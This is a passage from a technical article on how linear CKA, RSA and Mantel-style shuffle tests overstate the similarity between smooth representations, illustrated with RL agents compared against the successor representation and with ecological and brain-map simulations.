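| 3 | 2 | −0.71 | 0.61 | 0.37 | 0 |
| 4 | 1 | −1 | 0.53 | 0.28 | 0 |

With the SR's rows as features, the last two columns go into the formula:

CKA = (2 × 4 × 7.56) / (√(2 × 4²) × √(2 × 7.56² + 2 × 1.00² + 2 × 0.37² + 0.28²)) = 60.5 / (5.66 × 10.81) = 0.99.

The agent's representation has only the slowest pair of modes. The SR has all seven pairs, but the slowest holds 98% of the squared weight, so the similarity score between the two is the square root of 0.98, or 0.99.

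The other two scores depend on how similar two positions are at each number of steps apart.

| Steps apart | Agent: inner product | Entry of M | Agent: distance | SR rows: distance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.00 | 2.41 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 0.71 | 1.56 | 0.77 | 1.44 |
| 2 | 0.00 | 1.07 | 1.41 | 2.23 |
| 3 | −0.71 | 0.81 | 1.85 | 2.67 |
| 4 | −1.00 | 0.73 | 2.00 | 2.82 |

The Pearson correlation between all 64 entries of the agent's similarity matrix and those of M is 0.91. On a ring, every row of a matrix has the same mean, so subtracting the overall mean is equivalent to CKA's centring, and this correlation equals CKA with M itself as the kernel. Because the weights in M are not squared, the slowest pair holds only 83% of the squared weight. The correlation is the square root of that share, which is 0.91 rather than 0.99. Most of the mismatch comes from the peak on M's diagonal, where the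 SR counts the agent's presence at its starting position. Without the diagonal, the correlation is 0.98.

The Spearman RSA score is exactly 1 because both distances in the last two columns increase with every step, so they rank all 28 pairs of positions in the same order, with the same ties. The score is 1 for every γ between 0 and 1, since the SR's rows always become less similar with each step around the ring. Software may report slightly less than 1 if rounding errors break the ties. Pearson RSA, which uses the distances themselves, gives 0.999.

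Changing the activity of the two units shows that the scores depend on smoothness and not on how much information the network carries. Suppose the units have activity cos(3 × 2πj/8) and sin(3 × 2πj/8). The eight activity patterns are the same eight points on the circle, but each step the agent takes now moves the activity 135 degrees around the circle instead of 45. Each position still has its own point, so the network identifies positions as well as before, and it still makes no predictions. Its linear CKA with the SR is 0.05 and its Spearman RSA score is −0.21.

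These scores correctly measure a real similarity, but 0.99 is not evidence that an agent learned the SR in particular. An agent that had learned the SR exactly would score 1.00, and noise or a few unrelated units in a real network could easily hide the difference between the two scores. How often two *unrelated* smooth codes would score this high is a separate question that depends on the number of positions and dimensions, and eight positions are very few.

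### The discount factor and the width of the agent's tuning

The result doesn't depend on the agent's units being perfect sine waves. Suppose the network instead has eight units, one centred on each position, and each unit's activity is exp(−d²/2σ²) at d steps from its centre. A small σ makes the code nearly one-hot, while a large σ makes each unit respond across much of the ring. None of these codes involves learning about transitions. The table shows their linear CKA with the SR, using the SR's rows as features.

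| Agent's code | γ = 0 | γ = 0.5 | γ = 0.9 | γ = 0.99 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One-hot | 1.000 | 0.833 | 0.635 | 0.603 |
| Bumps, σ = 0.5 | 0.943 | 0.964 | 0.833 | 0.808 |
| Bumps, σ = 1 | 0.615 | 0.945 | 0.999 | 0.997 |
| Bumps, σ = 2 | 0.537 | 0.898 | 0.990 | 0.996 |
| Cosine and sine | 0.535 | 0.897 | 0.990 | 0.995 |

At γ = 0.9, bumps with σ = 1 match the SR even better than the cosine and sine do, because the bumps also contain a little of the second-slowest pair. At γ = 0.99, the three broad codes score within 0.002 of each other. A researcher who compares an agent with the SR at a high discount factor therefore learns little about the shape of the agent's tuning except that it is broad.

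A lower γ separates the codes better, but it also changes what the score measures. At γ = 0 the SR is the identity matrix, and a perfect score means only that all positions are equally different from each other. At γ = 0.5 the best match in the table is the narrow bump, which scores 0.964. Some researchers compute the score for many values of γ and report the highest. On an open ring this mostly measures the width of the agent's tuning, because almost any tuning width has some γ that fits it well.

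The score depends on how far the predictions reach compared with the size of the environment. On a ring of 64 positions, the cosine-and-sine agent scores only 0.67 at γ = 0.9, because the SR is a fairly narrow peak that takes many modes to represent. At γ = 0.99, the predictions reach much further around the ring and the score is 0.96. Inflation is therefore worst in small environments with high discount factors, which are common in this kind of research because small grids are easy to analyse and agents need a high γ to plan.

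Smoothness makes a high score likely but doesn't guarantee one, because the agent's representation must also have its variance in the right modes. With only the cosine unit, the agent cannot tell some positions apart, and its score on the eight-position ring at γ = 0.9 falls to 0.70.

### Walls

Walls change P and therefore the SR's modes. Stachenfeld, Botvinick and Gershman computed these modes for several layouts in *Design Principles of the Hippocampal Cognitive Map*. In an environment with several connected rooms, the slowest mode is nearly constant on each side of the main dividing wall and changes steeply at the doorway. In a hairpin maze, the slow modes look like waves along a straight track folded to fit the maze. A representation that encodes only the agent's coordinates has none of these features, so its overlap with the SR's modes falls below 1.

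A wall that divides a room in two may lower the similarity score of a coordinate code only moderately. A map with one value in the left half of the room and another in the right half shares 75% of its variance with a map that slopes gently from left to right, even though the two are about as different as broad left-to-right patterns can be.

The effect is larger on the eight-position ring. Suppose a wall between positions 8 and 1 turns the ring into a track, and an agent that hits the wall stays in place. The slowest mode now varies from one end of the track to the other and accounts for most of the SR's weight. The cosine-and-sine agent still treats positions 8 and 1 as neighbours, so its CKA at γ = 0.9 drops from 0.99 to 0.68.

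This is good evidence against that particular agent. But an agent with a single unit whose activity grows steadily from one end of the track to the other scores 0.96, and it has learned no predictions either. A wall can show whether an agent takes walls into account, but not whether it represents future visits or walking distance, because both change in the same way at the wall.

If an agent chooses only among the moves open to it, and so never bumps into walls, positions next to a wall have fewer exits and P is no longer symmetric. *Design Principles of the Hippocampal Cognitive Map* shows that the SR's modes are then those of a related symmetric matrix, the normalised graph Laplacian, with each position's value rescaled according to its number of exits. These modes are still wave-like but no longer exactly uncorrelated with each other. The simple formula with one sum therefore doesn't apply,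 but the general formula with the eigenvectors of MMᵀ still does.

### One-way travel

A directed policy is a limited test of whether a representation matches the SR or only distance. It makes the SR depend on direction, which distance does not, but similarity matrices are always symmetric and cannot capture that dependence. Suppose the agent on the open ring always moves clockwise. At γ = 0.9, its SR entry is 1.76 for its own position, 1.58 for the position one step ahead and 0.84 for the one behind. The compass-like agent does not represent this preference, and the correlation between its similarity matrix and M falls from 0.91 to 0.40. However, no symmetric matrix can correlate with M above 0.64 on this ring, so any agent would score low.

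The change barely affects linear CKA with the SR's rows as features, and the compass-like agent still scores 0.94. MMᵀ contains only the similarities between rows, and on a ring these depend on the distance between two positions, whichever way the agent travels. The modes are therefore the same waves as before, with somewhat more even weights.

Linear CKA and RSA on the rows cannot distinguish the SR of an agent that always moves clockwise from that of an agent that always moves anticlockwise. The two agents make opposite predictions, and the entrywise correlation between their SRs is −0.18. But MMᵀ is identical for the two, so both scores are exactly 1.

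The match is perfect only because all positions on a ring are equivalent. In a room with a goal, or on a track with ends, the two directions generally give different similarities between rows, and CKA can detect part of the difference. But CKA still compares only how similar positions are to each other, so testing whether an agent's predictions have the right direction requires a comparison that preserves direction, such as an entrywise correlation for a network with one output per position.

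## How the number of positions and dimensions sets the chance level

Linear CKA is never negative, so unrelated representations score above zero on average. On the ring of eight positions from the previous section, an agent that represents only its own position scored 0.99 against the SR. Reassigning its eight activity patterns to positions at random still gives an average score of 0.34. This chance level has an exact formula, which depends only on the number of positions and on how many dimensions carry the variance in each representation.

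### Deriving the shuffled mean

CKA is a weighted sum of the overlaps (u · w)² between the agent's patterns and the reference's patterns. Shuffling the positions in one representation moves the values around within its patterns but leaves its eigenvalues alone. The only unknown is therefore the average overlap between a pattern u and a shuffled pattern w. If π(k) is the position whose value lands on position k, the overlap is

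(Σ u_k w_π(k))² = Σ u_k² w_π(k)² + Σ u_k u_l w_π(k) w_π(l),

where the last sum runs over all pairs of different positions k and l.

The squared values of each pattern sum to 1, and every value of w is equally likely to land on every position, so w_π(k)² averages 1/n. The first sum therefore contributes 1/n. Centring makes the values of each pattern sum to zero, so the product of two different values of w averages −1/(n(n − 1)). For the same reason, the products u_k u_l add up to −1. The second sum contributes 1/(n(n − 1)), and the total is

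1/n + 1/(n(n − 1)) = 1/(n − 1).

Every pair of patterns has this average overlap, whatever the patterns look like. With eigenvalues a_i for the agent and b_j for the reference, the mean CKA over all shuffles is

(Σ a_i)(Σ b_j) / [(n − 1) √(Σ a_i² · Σ b_j²)] = √(PR_X · PR_Y) / (n − 1),

where PR is the participation ratio, (Σ a_i)² / Σ a_i².

*Tests of independence and Beyond* (Josse and Holmes, 2013) credits this result to Kazi-Aoual and colleagues, who published it in 1995 for the RV coefficient, an older statistic identical to linear CKA. *Exact first moments of the RV coefficient by invariant orthogonal integration* (Bavaud, 2022) gets the same mean by averaging over all rotations of one representation instead of all shuffles.

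The participation ratio measures how many dimensions carry the variance. If k eigenvalues are equal and the rest are zero, it is k. It ranges from 1 to n − 1, and reaches n − 1 when all positions are equally far apart.

The ring agent has two equal eigenvalues, so its participation ratio is 2. The SR at γ = 0.9 has seven eigenvalues, but the two largest dominate, so its participation ratio is only 2.82. The shuffled mean is therefore √(2 × 2.82) / 7 = 0.34. The table shows how the shuffled mean changes with the discount factor and ring size, using the same cosine-and-sine agent and the SR's rows as features.

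| Positions | γ | Participation ratio of the SR | Shuffled mean | Actual score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 0 | 7.0 | 0.53 | 0.53 |
| 8 | 0.5 | 4.9 | 0.45 | 0.90 |
| 8 | 0.9 | 2.8 | 0.34 | 0.99 |
| 64 | 0.9 | 12.1 | 0.08 | 0.67 |
| 64 | 0.99 | 3.7 | 0.04 | 0.96 |

Increasing the number of positions from 8 to 64 at γ = 0.9 lowers the chance level from 0.34 to 0.08, even though the SR's participation ratio more than quadruples. At γ = 0, all positions are equivalent in the SR, so shuffling cannot change the score, and the chance level equals the actual score of 0.53.

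### High dimensionality and smoothness do different things

High dimensionality and smoothness can each make CKA misleadingly high, and the two are easy to confuse. At each ring size in the table, raising γ makes the SR smoother, which lowers the shuffled mean but raises the actual score. The same contrast appears when different codes on the open 5-by-5 grid are compared with the SR's rows at γ = 0.8.

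| Agent's code | Participation ratio | Shuffled mean | Actual score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coordinates | 2.0 | 0.18 | 0.83 |
| The SR's own rows | 9.4 | 0.39 | 1.00 |
| Independent random activity, 512 units | about 23 | 0.61 | about 0.61 |
| One-hot | 24.0 | 0.63 | 0.63 |

The random network scores 0.61 because it has so many units. With 512 independent units, the random differences between positions average out, leaving all 25 positions about equally far apart, nearly as in a one-hot code. Two unrelated networks like this have an average CKA of 0.95 with each other. Gröger, Wen and Brbić (2026), in *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, prove a related result for representations that have independent units and share part of their signal. If the number of positions stays fixed, CKA approaches 1 as the number of units grows, however small the shared part is.

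Noise can have the same effect. *The Truth Lies Somewhere in the Middle (of the Generated Tokens)* (2026) reports that adding equal noise in all directions to a language model's representations raised their ordinary CKA with another representation, although noise can only obscure a real relationship. Under the formula, this can happen because such noise spreads the variance over more dimensions and so raises the participation ratio.

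A smooth code, by contrast, has a low chance level and a high actual score, because its variance is concentrated in a few broad patterns that it shares with the SR. Subtracting the chance level from the coordinate code's score still leaves 0.65, compared with zero for the random network.

The spread of the shuffled scores matters as well. Bavaud's formula for their variance under random rotation is

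2(n − 1 − PR_X)(n − 1 − PR_Y) / [(n − 2)(n − 1)²(n + 1)].

This is zero if either participation ratio has its maximum value of n − 1, as with the one-hot code. For the coordinate code it gives a standard deviation of about 0.04, so the actual score is about 15 standard deviations above the mean. Shuffling gives a slightly different distribution, but not different enough to matter here. By this standard the coordinate code looks like overwhelming evidence for the SR, although it contains no predictions.

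### Debiased CKA

Much of the chance level comes from the diagonal of the Gram matrices. A diagonal entry is the squared length of one activity pattern, which is never negative, so any two Gram matrices agree there to some extent. Off-diagonal entries can be positive or negative, and their products tend to cancel if the representations are unrelated.

Debiased CKA ignores the diagonal and centres the remaining entries in a way that takes the omission into account. If R_i is the sum of row i without its diagonal entry and S is the sum of all the R_i, each entry off the diagonal becomes

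K̃(i, j) = K(i, j) − (R_i + R_j)/(n − 2) + S/((n − 1)(n − 2)).

Every row of K̃ then sums to zero. The score is the cosine similarity between K̃ and the reference's Gram matrix after the same transformation. It can be negative, and its mean over all shuffles is exactly zero. An older correction by Smilde and colleagues deletes the diagonal after ordinary centring, but Josse and Holmes note that later work found this leaves some bias.

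*Correcting Biased Centered Kernel Alignment Measures in Biological and Artificial Neural Networks* (Murphy, Zylberberg and Fyshe, 2024) shows how much the correction can matter. It compares two image-recognition networks with recordings from people who viewed the same pictures. The fMRI (brain scanner) recordings covered 720 pictures, and the MEG (magnetic sensor) recordings covered 1,854. Ordinary CKA was high even when random numbers replaced the recordings. Shuffling the pictures in the real recordings lowered it only slightly for fMRI and not at all for MEG. Debiased CKA was zero for the random and shuffled data. With the pictures in the correct order, it was slightly positive for fMRI but still about zero for MEG, so the apparently strong match between the networks and the MEG data came entirely from the chance level.

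This correction does not remove the effect of smoothness. The debiased CKA between the ring agent and the SR at γ = 0.9 is 0.996, slightly higher than the ordinary 0.990. On a ring, debiased CKA equals the Pearson correlation between the off-diagonal entries of the two Gram matrices, and two smooth codes agree best on the entries for neighbouring and distant positions. Debiased CKA is undefined for the one-hot code, whose off-diagonal entries are all zero. Debiased CKA therefore measures how an agent arranges positions, not whether it merely tells them apart, which is an advantage when testing whether the agent learned the SR.

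The name "debiased" is accurate only if the rows are a random sample from a larger population, such as a few hundred pictures out of all possible ones. In a grid world, the 25 positions are usually the whole population, so ordinary CKA has no sampling error from the choice of positions. Researchers still need to know its chance level.

Recording only some of the neurons can cause a different error. According to *Estimating Neural Representation Alignment from Sparsely Sampled Inputs and Features* (2025), it can make the usual debiased estimate arbitrarily low for perfectly aligned systems, and the error grows with the dimensionality of the representation. This is a serious problem for brain recordings but seldom affects studies of artificial agents, where researchers can read out every unit.

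### Null-calibrated similarity

Debiasing sets the average chance score to zero but does not show how far above zero a score must be to stand out. It also needs a separate derivation for each similarity measure. Gröger and colleagues propose a procedure for any measure with a known maximum:

1. Compute the actual score s.
2. Run a shuffle test and keep the shuffled scores.
3. Put the actual score and the shuffled scores in order and take a high percentile τ, usually the 95th. With 999 shuffles, this is the 950th of the 1,000 values.
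4. Report (s − τ) / (s_max − τ), or zero if this is negative.

For CKA, the maximum score s_max is 1. A perfect match keeps its score of 1, and any score that random pairing reaches at least 5% of the time becomes zero. The authors recommend reporting the p-value alongside the calibrated score, because the calibrated score depends on the chosen percentile.

The procedure also works when a researcher reports only the best of several scores. For example, a researcher might compare every layer of an agent with the SR and report the highest score, which tends to rise with the number of layers even if none of them is related to the SR. To correct for this, the researcher applies the same shuffle to all layers, takes the highest score from each shuffle and calibrates the reported maximum against those maxima. The same approach applies when a researcher tries many discount factors and reports the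 best one.

In simulations with unrelated random data, ordinary CKA rose with the ratio of units to rows, while the calibrated scores stayed at zero and the false positive rate was at or below 5%. Gröger and colleagues also re-examined a claim that language and vision models become more alike as they grow. Across 204 pairs of models and 1,024 captioned images, the correlation between linear CKA and the language models' ability fell from 0.86 to 0.45 after calibration. For a measure of how many nearest neighbours two representations share, the correlation with ability stayed at about 0.85.

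The chance level of that second measure is k/(n − 1), where k is the number of neighbours. This does not depend on the number of units, so the measure is good for comparing models of different widths. On a grid, however, agreement about neighbours is one of the first effects of smoothness.

Calibration barely changes the ring example. The shuffled scores have a mean of 0.34 and a standard deviation of 0.15, which puts the 95th percentile at roughly 0.6. The calibrated score is then about 0.97. Only 16 of the 40,320 orderings of eight positions score as high as the actual one: the eight rotations of the ring and their mirror images. A test over all orderings would therefore give p = 0.0004, even though the agent has learned no predictions.

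### High scores from mismatched game frames

The same thing happened with real agents in a study where the two sets of rows did not correspond. In *What Does a ProcGen Generalization Gap Measure?*, Keshari (2026) trained agents on ProcGen, a set of video games that generate new levels automatically. Each agent learned on 200 levels and then played 100 new ones. The agents used two network designs, a standard one called IMPALA and a variant called FPN that combines image features at several scales, with three training runs of each per game.

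To find out whether the networks represented familiar and new levels differently, Keshari computed linear CKA between a network's activity on 1,024 frames from training levels and its activity on 1,024 frames from new levels. CKA requires row i to be the same input in both matrices, but here the two frames came from different levels. Averaged over the training runs, the scores were 13 to 86 standard deviations above the chance level, which is where one might expect them to be without a valid pairing.

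To find the cause, Keshari ran a two-by-two control with 512 frames on each side. The frames from training levels were compared either with frames from new levels or with other frames from training levels, and either in an order that matched the time steps within the episodes or with one side shuffled. These are the results for fruitbot, one of the games:

| | IMPALA | FPN |
|---|---|---|
| Training and new levels, time steps matched | 0.259 | 0.081 |
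| Training and training levels, time steps matched | 0.251 | 0.097 |
| Training and new levels, shuffled | 0.040 | 0.015 |
| Training and training levels, shuffled | 0.039 | 0.014 |

Whether the levels were new made little difference to the scores, but shuffling cut them by a factor of 5.6 to 7.0. The networks' activity evidently changes over an episode in a similar way on different levels, so two frames from the same time step are more alike than two random frames. The original comparison had measured this shared timing, and Keshari concluded that it was not a valid test of whether the networks treated new levels differently.

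The participation ratio also explains why the original comparison on fruitbot was misleading. IMPALA scored 0.144 and FPN 0.042, so IMPALA's score was 3.44 times FPN's. But IMPALA also had the higher participation ratio, 22.6 against 7.4, and the formula gives chance levels of 0.023 for IMPALA and 0.008 for FPN. Relative to chance, IMPALA's score was only 1.14 times FPN's. In the three individual training runs, this figure was 1.18, 0.95 and 1.48, so there is no clear evidence that the designs differ.

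The formulas also show why such low scores can be so many standard deviations above chance. With 1,024 rows and these participation ratios, Bavaud's variance gives a standard deviation of about 0.0014, so a score of 0.144 is about 90 standard deviations above the chance level of 0.023. The ring agent's score of 0.99 is only 4.5 standard deviations above its chance level, because the ring has just eight positions. The number of standard deviations mostly reflects the number of rows and is a poor measure of how similar two representations are.

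The control covers few training runs, and the results table includes only one other game, starpilot, where scores were much lower but shuffling also reduced them. Still, the conclusion does not depend on the exact numbers. Comparing training levels with each other gave almost the same score as comparing them with new levels, which is hard to explain if the score measured anything about new levels.

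Shuffling corrects for the number of rows and for dimensionality, because the shuffled data keep the same number of rows and the same eigenvalues as the original. It does not correct for an ordering that both sets of rows share, because it removes that ordering from the shuffled data but not from the real data. The shared ordering was time within an episode in ProcGen, and in a grid world it is the layout of the room, which shapes both the agent's input and the SR.

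This violates a condition of Gröger and colleagues' guarantee on false positives. The rows must be exchangeable, meaning that if the representations are unrelated, every pairing of rows is equally likely. For rows that fall into groups, they recommend shuffling only in ways that preserve the groups. For example, Keshari could have shuffled frames only within the same time step, which would have kept the shared timing in the null data. A grid has no such groups, because each position occurs only once and resembles its neighbours, which in turn resemble theirs.

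## Simulations of shuffle tests on unrelated smooth maps

Ecologists and geneticists often test whether two quantities, such as a population's genes and the local climate, are related across a map. Both quantities usually vary smoothly from place to place, which creates the same problem that agent researchers have with positions on a grid. Several groups have therefore simulated pairs of unrelated smooth maps and counted how often a shuffle test indicated a relationship. The rate should be 5%, but Guillot and Rousset (2012), in *Dismantling the Mantel tests*, found rates of up to 57.5%.

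### Shuffling one map or a whole matrix

When two maps each have one number per position, the shuffle test reassigns one map's values to random positions. A distance matrix needs more care because shuffling its entries individually would break up the groups of distances that share a position.

The Mantel test shuffles the positions instead. Mantel introduced it in 1967 to look for clusters of cancer cases in space and time. Swapping positions 3 and 7 swaps rows 3 and 7 of the matrix, and also columns 3 and 7. Mantel's statistic is the sum of the products of matching entries. Pearson correlation gives the same p-value, because shuffling changes neither the mean nor the spread of either list of distances. Testing an RSA score by shuffling positions is therefore a Mantel test, even if the paper doesn't use that name. Shuffling the rows of X before computing CKA reorders X's Gram matrix in the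 same way.

The Mantel test keeps these groups together, but it still assumes that the positions are exchangeable. For a single map, this means every reordering of its values is as probable as the original order, which is true of independent random numbers but not of a smooth map.

A shuffle test can fail badly even in a corridor of five cells. Suppose a coin flip decides whether each unit's activity rises steadily (1, 2, 3, 4, 5) or falls steadily (5, 4, 3, 2, 1). Two such units are unrelated because their coin flips are independent, yet their correlation is always 1 or −1. Only two of the 120 possible orderings of the five values give a correlation of 1 or −1, so a two-sided test always gives p = 2/120 = 0.017. At a significance threshold of 0.05, its false positive rate is 100%.

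The shuffled maps in this test look like 3, 1, 5, 2, 4, which no unit in the corridor could produce. Guillot and Rousset describe the same general problem. The shuffled scores are typical of two independent maps when only one is smooth, but a sound test needs scores from independent maps that are both smooth.

### Effective sample size

The correlation between two unrelated smooth maps is still zero on average, but it varies much more from pair to pair than shuffling suggests. Its variance is approximately

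Var(r) ≈ (1/n²) Σ ρ_x(i, j) ρ_y(i, j), summed over all positions i and j.

Here ρ_x(i, j) is the correlation between the first map's values at positions i and j, taken over all the maps that the same process could have produced, and ρ_y(i, j) is the same for the second map. The n terms with i = j are each 1. If only one map is smooth, or neither is, all other terms are zero because at least one of the two correlations is zero, and the variance is 1/n. If both are smooth, the terms for nearby positions are positive and the variance is larger.

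Clifford, Richardson and Hémon used this variance in 1989 to define an effective sample size, n_eff = 1 + 1/Var(r). This is roughly the number of independent positions at which the correlation would vary as much as it really does. In 1993, Dutilleul refined the formula to allow for the subtraction of each map's mean:

n_eff = 1 + tr(HΣ_x) · tr(HΣ_y) / tr(HΣ_x HΣ_y),

where Σ_x and Σ_y hold the covariances between positions and H is the centring matrix from the CKA formula. If the two maps are equally smooth, the fraction is the participation ratio of their centred covariance matrix. A map that consists mostly of a few broad modes therefore has a small effective sample size, however many positions it covers. To test a correlation, the researcher replaces n with n_eff in the usual formula, t = r√(n_eff − 2) / √(1 − r²), and uses n_eff − 2 degrees of freedom.

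Suppose all ten cells in each column of a 10-by-10 grid have the same value, and the ten column values are independent. The map has 100 positions but only ten independent values. Clifford's version gives n_eff = 11 and Dutilleul's gives exactly 10.

For two unrelated maps of this kind, a correlation above 0.20 or below −0.20 would be significant at the 5% level if the 100 positions were independent, and a shuffle test gives about the same threshold. But the correlation over the 100 positions equals the correlation over the ten column values, for which the correct threshold is 0.63. About 59% of unrelated pairs have correlations larger than 0.20 in size, so most of them come out as significantly related in the shuffle test.

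The false positive rate rises if the researcher divides the same room into smaller cells. For a map equivalent to ten independent positions, it is about 26% with 25 cells, 59% with 100 and 79% with 400. The extra cells lower the threshold without adding independent information.

The same formula applies to maps as smooth as the SR. On the open 5-by-5 grid at γ = 0.8, the SR's rows have a participation ratio of 9.4, so for two random maps with the same mixture of modes, the 25 positions give an effective sample size of about 10. Between a fifth and a quarter of unrelated pairs pass the shuffle test. On a ring of 64 positions at γ = 0.99, the effective sample size is about 5 and roughly two thirds of unrelated pairs pass.

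### Simulations of the Mantel test

Guillot and Rousset measured these false positive rates for distance matrices. They placed 50 or 200 sites at irregular positions in a square of width 1 and generated two independent random maps. In each map, the covariance between two sites was exp(−distance/κ), so a larger κ meant a smoother map. They computed the distances between the sites' values in each map and ran a Mantel test with 10,000 shuffles. They repeated this with 200 pairs of maps for each setting.

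They also ran the partial Mantel test, which is supposed to adjust for the geographic distance between sites, and repeated it on maps with a slope added across the square.

| κ | Sites | Mantel | Partial Mantel | Partial Mantel, with slope |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50 | 6% | 4% | 4% |
| 0 | 200 | 3% | 2.5% | 5.5% |
| 0.3 | 50 | 19% | 12% | 23.5% |
| 0.3 | 200 | 35% | 35.5% | 45.5% |
| 0.7 | 50 | 30.5% | 24.5% | 40% |
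| 0.7 | 200 | 48.5% | 55% | 57.5% |

With only 200 pairs per setting, the standard error is about 1.5 percentage points for a rate near 5% and about 3.5 for a rate near 50%. The results for κ = 0 are therefore consistent with a sound test, but those for smooth maps clearly are not. The partial test had fewer false positives than the simple test with 50 sites, but not with 200. As in the calculation above, having more sites in the same area made the problem worse.

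In a room ten cells wide, κ = 0.3 gives a correlation of 0.72 between adjacent cells, and κ = 0.7 gives 0.87. Neither correlation is extreme for an agent whose network receives coordinates or overlapping views.

Average correlations can hide this problem completely. In the 50-site setting where the partial test did worst, the average partial correlation was only 0.005. Guillot and Rousset use this figure to criticise an earlier study that defended the partial test by reporting average correlations without false positive rates.

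Crabot, Clappe and colleagues (2019) varied more features of the data in *Testing the Mantel statistic with a spatially-constrained permutation procedure*. Their standard setting had 225 sites and five independent maps per data set, so each distance combined five values, much as an agent's distances combine many units. They also tried one and ten maps, 100 and 400 sites, and a regular square grid, with 1,000 simulations per setting. The false positive rate rose with smoothness and with the number of maps. It was somewhat lower on the regular grid, where the mildest smoothness caused no excess false positives.

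They also found that the bias fell as the number of sites increased, which seems to contradict Guillot and Rousset. This is probably because the two studies defined smoothness differently. Guillot and Rousset kept smoothness fixed relative to the width of the square, so extra sites only sampled the same hills and valleys more densely. Crabot and colleagues made each site's value depend on those of its neighbours, with a fixed strength. Extra sites brought the neighbours closer together, so each hill covered a smaller part of the area.

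Both situations occur in grid worlds. Dividing a room into smaller cells resembles Guillot and Rousset's design, while enlarging the room for an agent whose activity is smooth over a fixed number of cells resembles that of Crabot and colleagues. Enlarging the room is better, but it does not solve the problem for a single pair of maps. If one position in ten is effectively independent, the false positive rate is 59% with 100 positions and still about 54% with a very large number.

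### When the shuffle test works

In *Benchmarking the Mantel test and derived methods for testing association*, Quilodrán, Currat and Montoya-Burgos (2023) reach a more favourable conclusion. They repeated Guillot and Rousset's design but gave the two maps different amounts of smoothness, from κ = 0 to κ = 1. If only one map was smooth, the false positive rate stayed below 5%. The rate became clearly too high once κ exceeded about 0.2 in both maps, and reached about 40% for the simple Mantel test and 30% for the partial test.

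They found the same pattern in a more realistic simulation of two unrelated species. Each species had twelve populations in a row that evolved for 100 generations, either in isolation or with migration between neighbouring populations. Migration made neighbouring populations genetically similar. The Mantel test between the two species gave too many false positives only when both had migration.

This agrees with the variance formula, and it means researchers can trust a shuffle test on an agent whose activity would have no spatial structure under the null hypothesis, even though the SR is smooth. For example, if an agent has no memory and receives an unrelated code for every position, its activity before training should be roughly exchangeable between positions. A significant score after training is then good evidence that training introduced spatial structure, although that structure need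 not be the SR.

Quilodrán and colleagues also defend the Mantel test against the complaint that it misses real relationships. When they gave two variables a correlation of 0.5 at 50 sites and then converted them to distances, the average Mantel correlation was 0.16 and a two-sided test missed 19% of the relationships. When they imposed the same correlation on the distances themselves, the average was 0.48 and the test missed practically none. A correlation of −0.5 between the original variables became 0.15 between the distances. The conversion discards the sign because a map and its mirror image have the same distances. This isn't a problem for RSA if the hypothesis is about distances, as it usually is.

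Their advice for two smooth variables is less convincing. They suggest dividing the significance threshold by the ratio of the false positive rate to 5%. If the rate is 40%, for example, the threshold becomes 0.05/8, or about 0.006. This correction is too small, because the false positive rate falls much more slowly than the threshold.

In the example where 100 positions carry only as much information as ten independent ones, the false-positive rate is 59%, so the rule divides the threshold by about 12. About 43% of unrelated pairs would still pass. Lowering the true rate to 5% would require a shuffle p-value threshold of around two in a trillion, but a test with 999 shuffles cannot give a p-value below 0.001.

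### Brain maps

Brain researchers also compare smooth maps, such as those of gene activity and cortical thickness. According to *Generation of surrogate brain maps preserving spatial autocorrelation through random rotation*, smoothness in such maps typically extends over tens of millimetres, and the resulting loss of degrees of freedom leads to spurious associations.

Markello and Misic (2021) compared ten ways of testing whether two brain maps are related. They ran the tests on simulated maps whose smoothness and true correlation they could control. Their documentation, *Spatial null models*, describes the two tests that ignore smoothness. One uses the textbook distribution for independent data, and the other reshuffles a map's values at random. These two consistently gave too many false positives. Methods that preserve smoothness did better, though not perfectly.

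This is useful support because the cortex is a folded surface, unlike the flat squares in the ecological simulations, so the failure evidently does not depend on one particular geometry. However, most of these tests compare just two maps, and an agent has hundreds of units.

### Networks with many units

Having many units makes the problem worse. The chance correlation between a single pair of maps can be positive or negative, and it averages zero. RSA and CKA instead compare which pairs of positions have similar activity in each representation. If both representations consist of smooth maps, both have similar activity at nearby positions, so their agreement is positive on average.

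Crabot and colleagues explain the effect of additional maps by the greater variety of patterns, which gives more opportunities for chance agreement. A short calculation suggests a different explanation. Suppose a network has d units, each of which is an independent random smooth map, and PR is the participation ratio of the maps' covariance matrix. A second network has d units of the same kind, none of which has anything to do with the first network's units. Averaging the top and bottom of the CKA formula separately gives an expected score of about

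CKA ≈ d / (d + 1 + PR).

The score approaches 1 as d grows. Each unit contributes its own random pattern, but these patterns average out in the Gram matrix, leaving the fall-off in similarity across the room, which both networks share. Comparing one such network with a fixed reference that has the same fall-off gives approximately the square root of this expression.

The table shows the formula's results for the open 5-by-5 grid. The units are as smooth as the SR's rows at γ = 0.8, which gives PR = 9.4.

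| Units per network | Two unrelated networks | One network and the SR | Shuffled mean, network and SR |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.09 | 0.30 | 0.13 |
| 5 | 0.32 | 0.57 | 0.23 |
| 50 | 0.83 | 0.91 | 0.36 |
| 512 | 0.98 | 0.99 | 0.39 |

With only five units, the average score against the SR is about eight standard deviations above the shuffled mean. With 512 units, nearly every such network passes the test. The rates of 20% to 60% from simulations with single maps are therefore too low for most agents.

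It is debatable whether these results are false positives, because the network's similarity between positions does fall off as the SR predicts. Lyle and Rowland's idealised network, whose features approach M multiplied by random numbers, would produce random smooth maps of this kind. But a blurred view of the room could produce the same scores, so the p-value gives no evidence of where the smoothness came from.

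### A fixed reference

In most of these simulations, both maps are random. But in a grid world, the researcher calculates the SR from the rules, so the SR is fixed and only the agent varies. The false positive rate then depends on the particular SR used as the reference, as well as on how smooth it is overall.

If a fixed map y has mean zero and length 1, the average squared correlation between y and a random smooth map is roughly the share of the random map's variance that lies in the pattern y. On the same 5-by-5 grid, the slowest mode, a slope from one wall to the opposite one, accounts for 19% of that variance. Under shuffling, the average squared correlation would be only 1/24, or 4%. The shuffle test is therefore far too lenient for the slope, and almost 40% of random smooth maps correlate significantly with it. The finest mode, which is close to a checkerboard, accounts for only 0.5%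 of the variance, so the test is far too strict for it and random smooth maps almost never reach significance.

Guillot and Rousset also tested a fixed map, the real elevation of 196 sites in Cameroon. They simulated a second variable with the smoothness that an earlier study had estimated for infection with the parasitic worm *Loa loa* in that area. The simulated infection was independent of elevation, but the partial Mantel test was significant in 27.5% of 200 runs.

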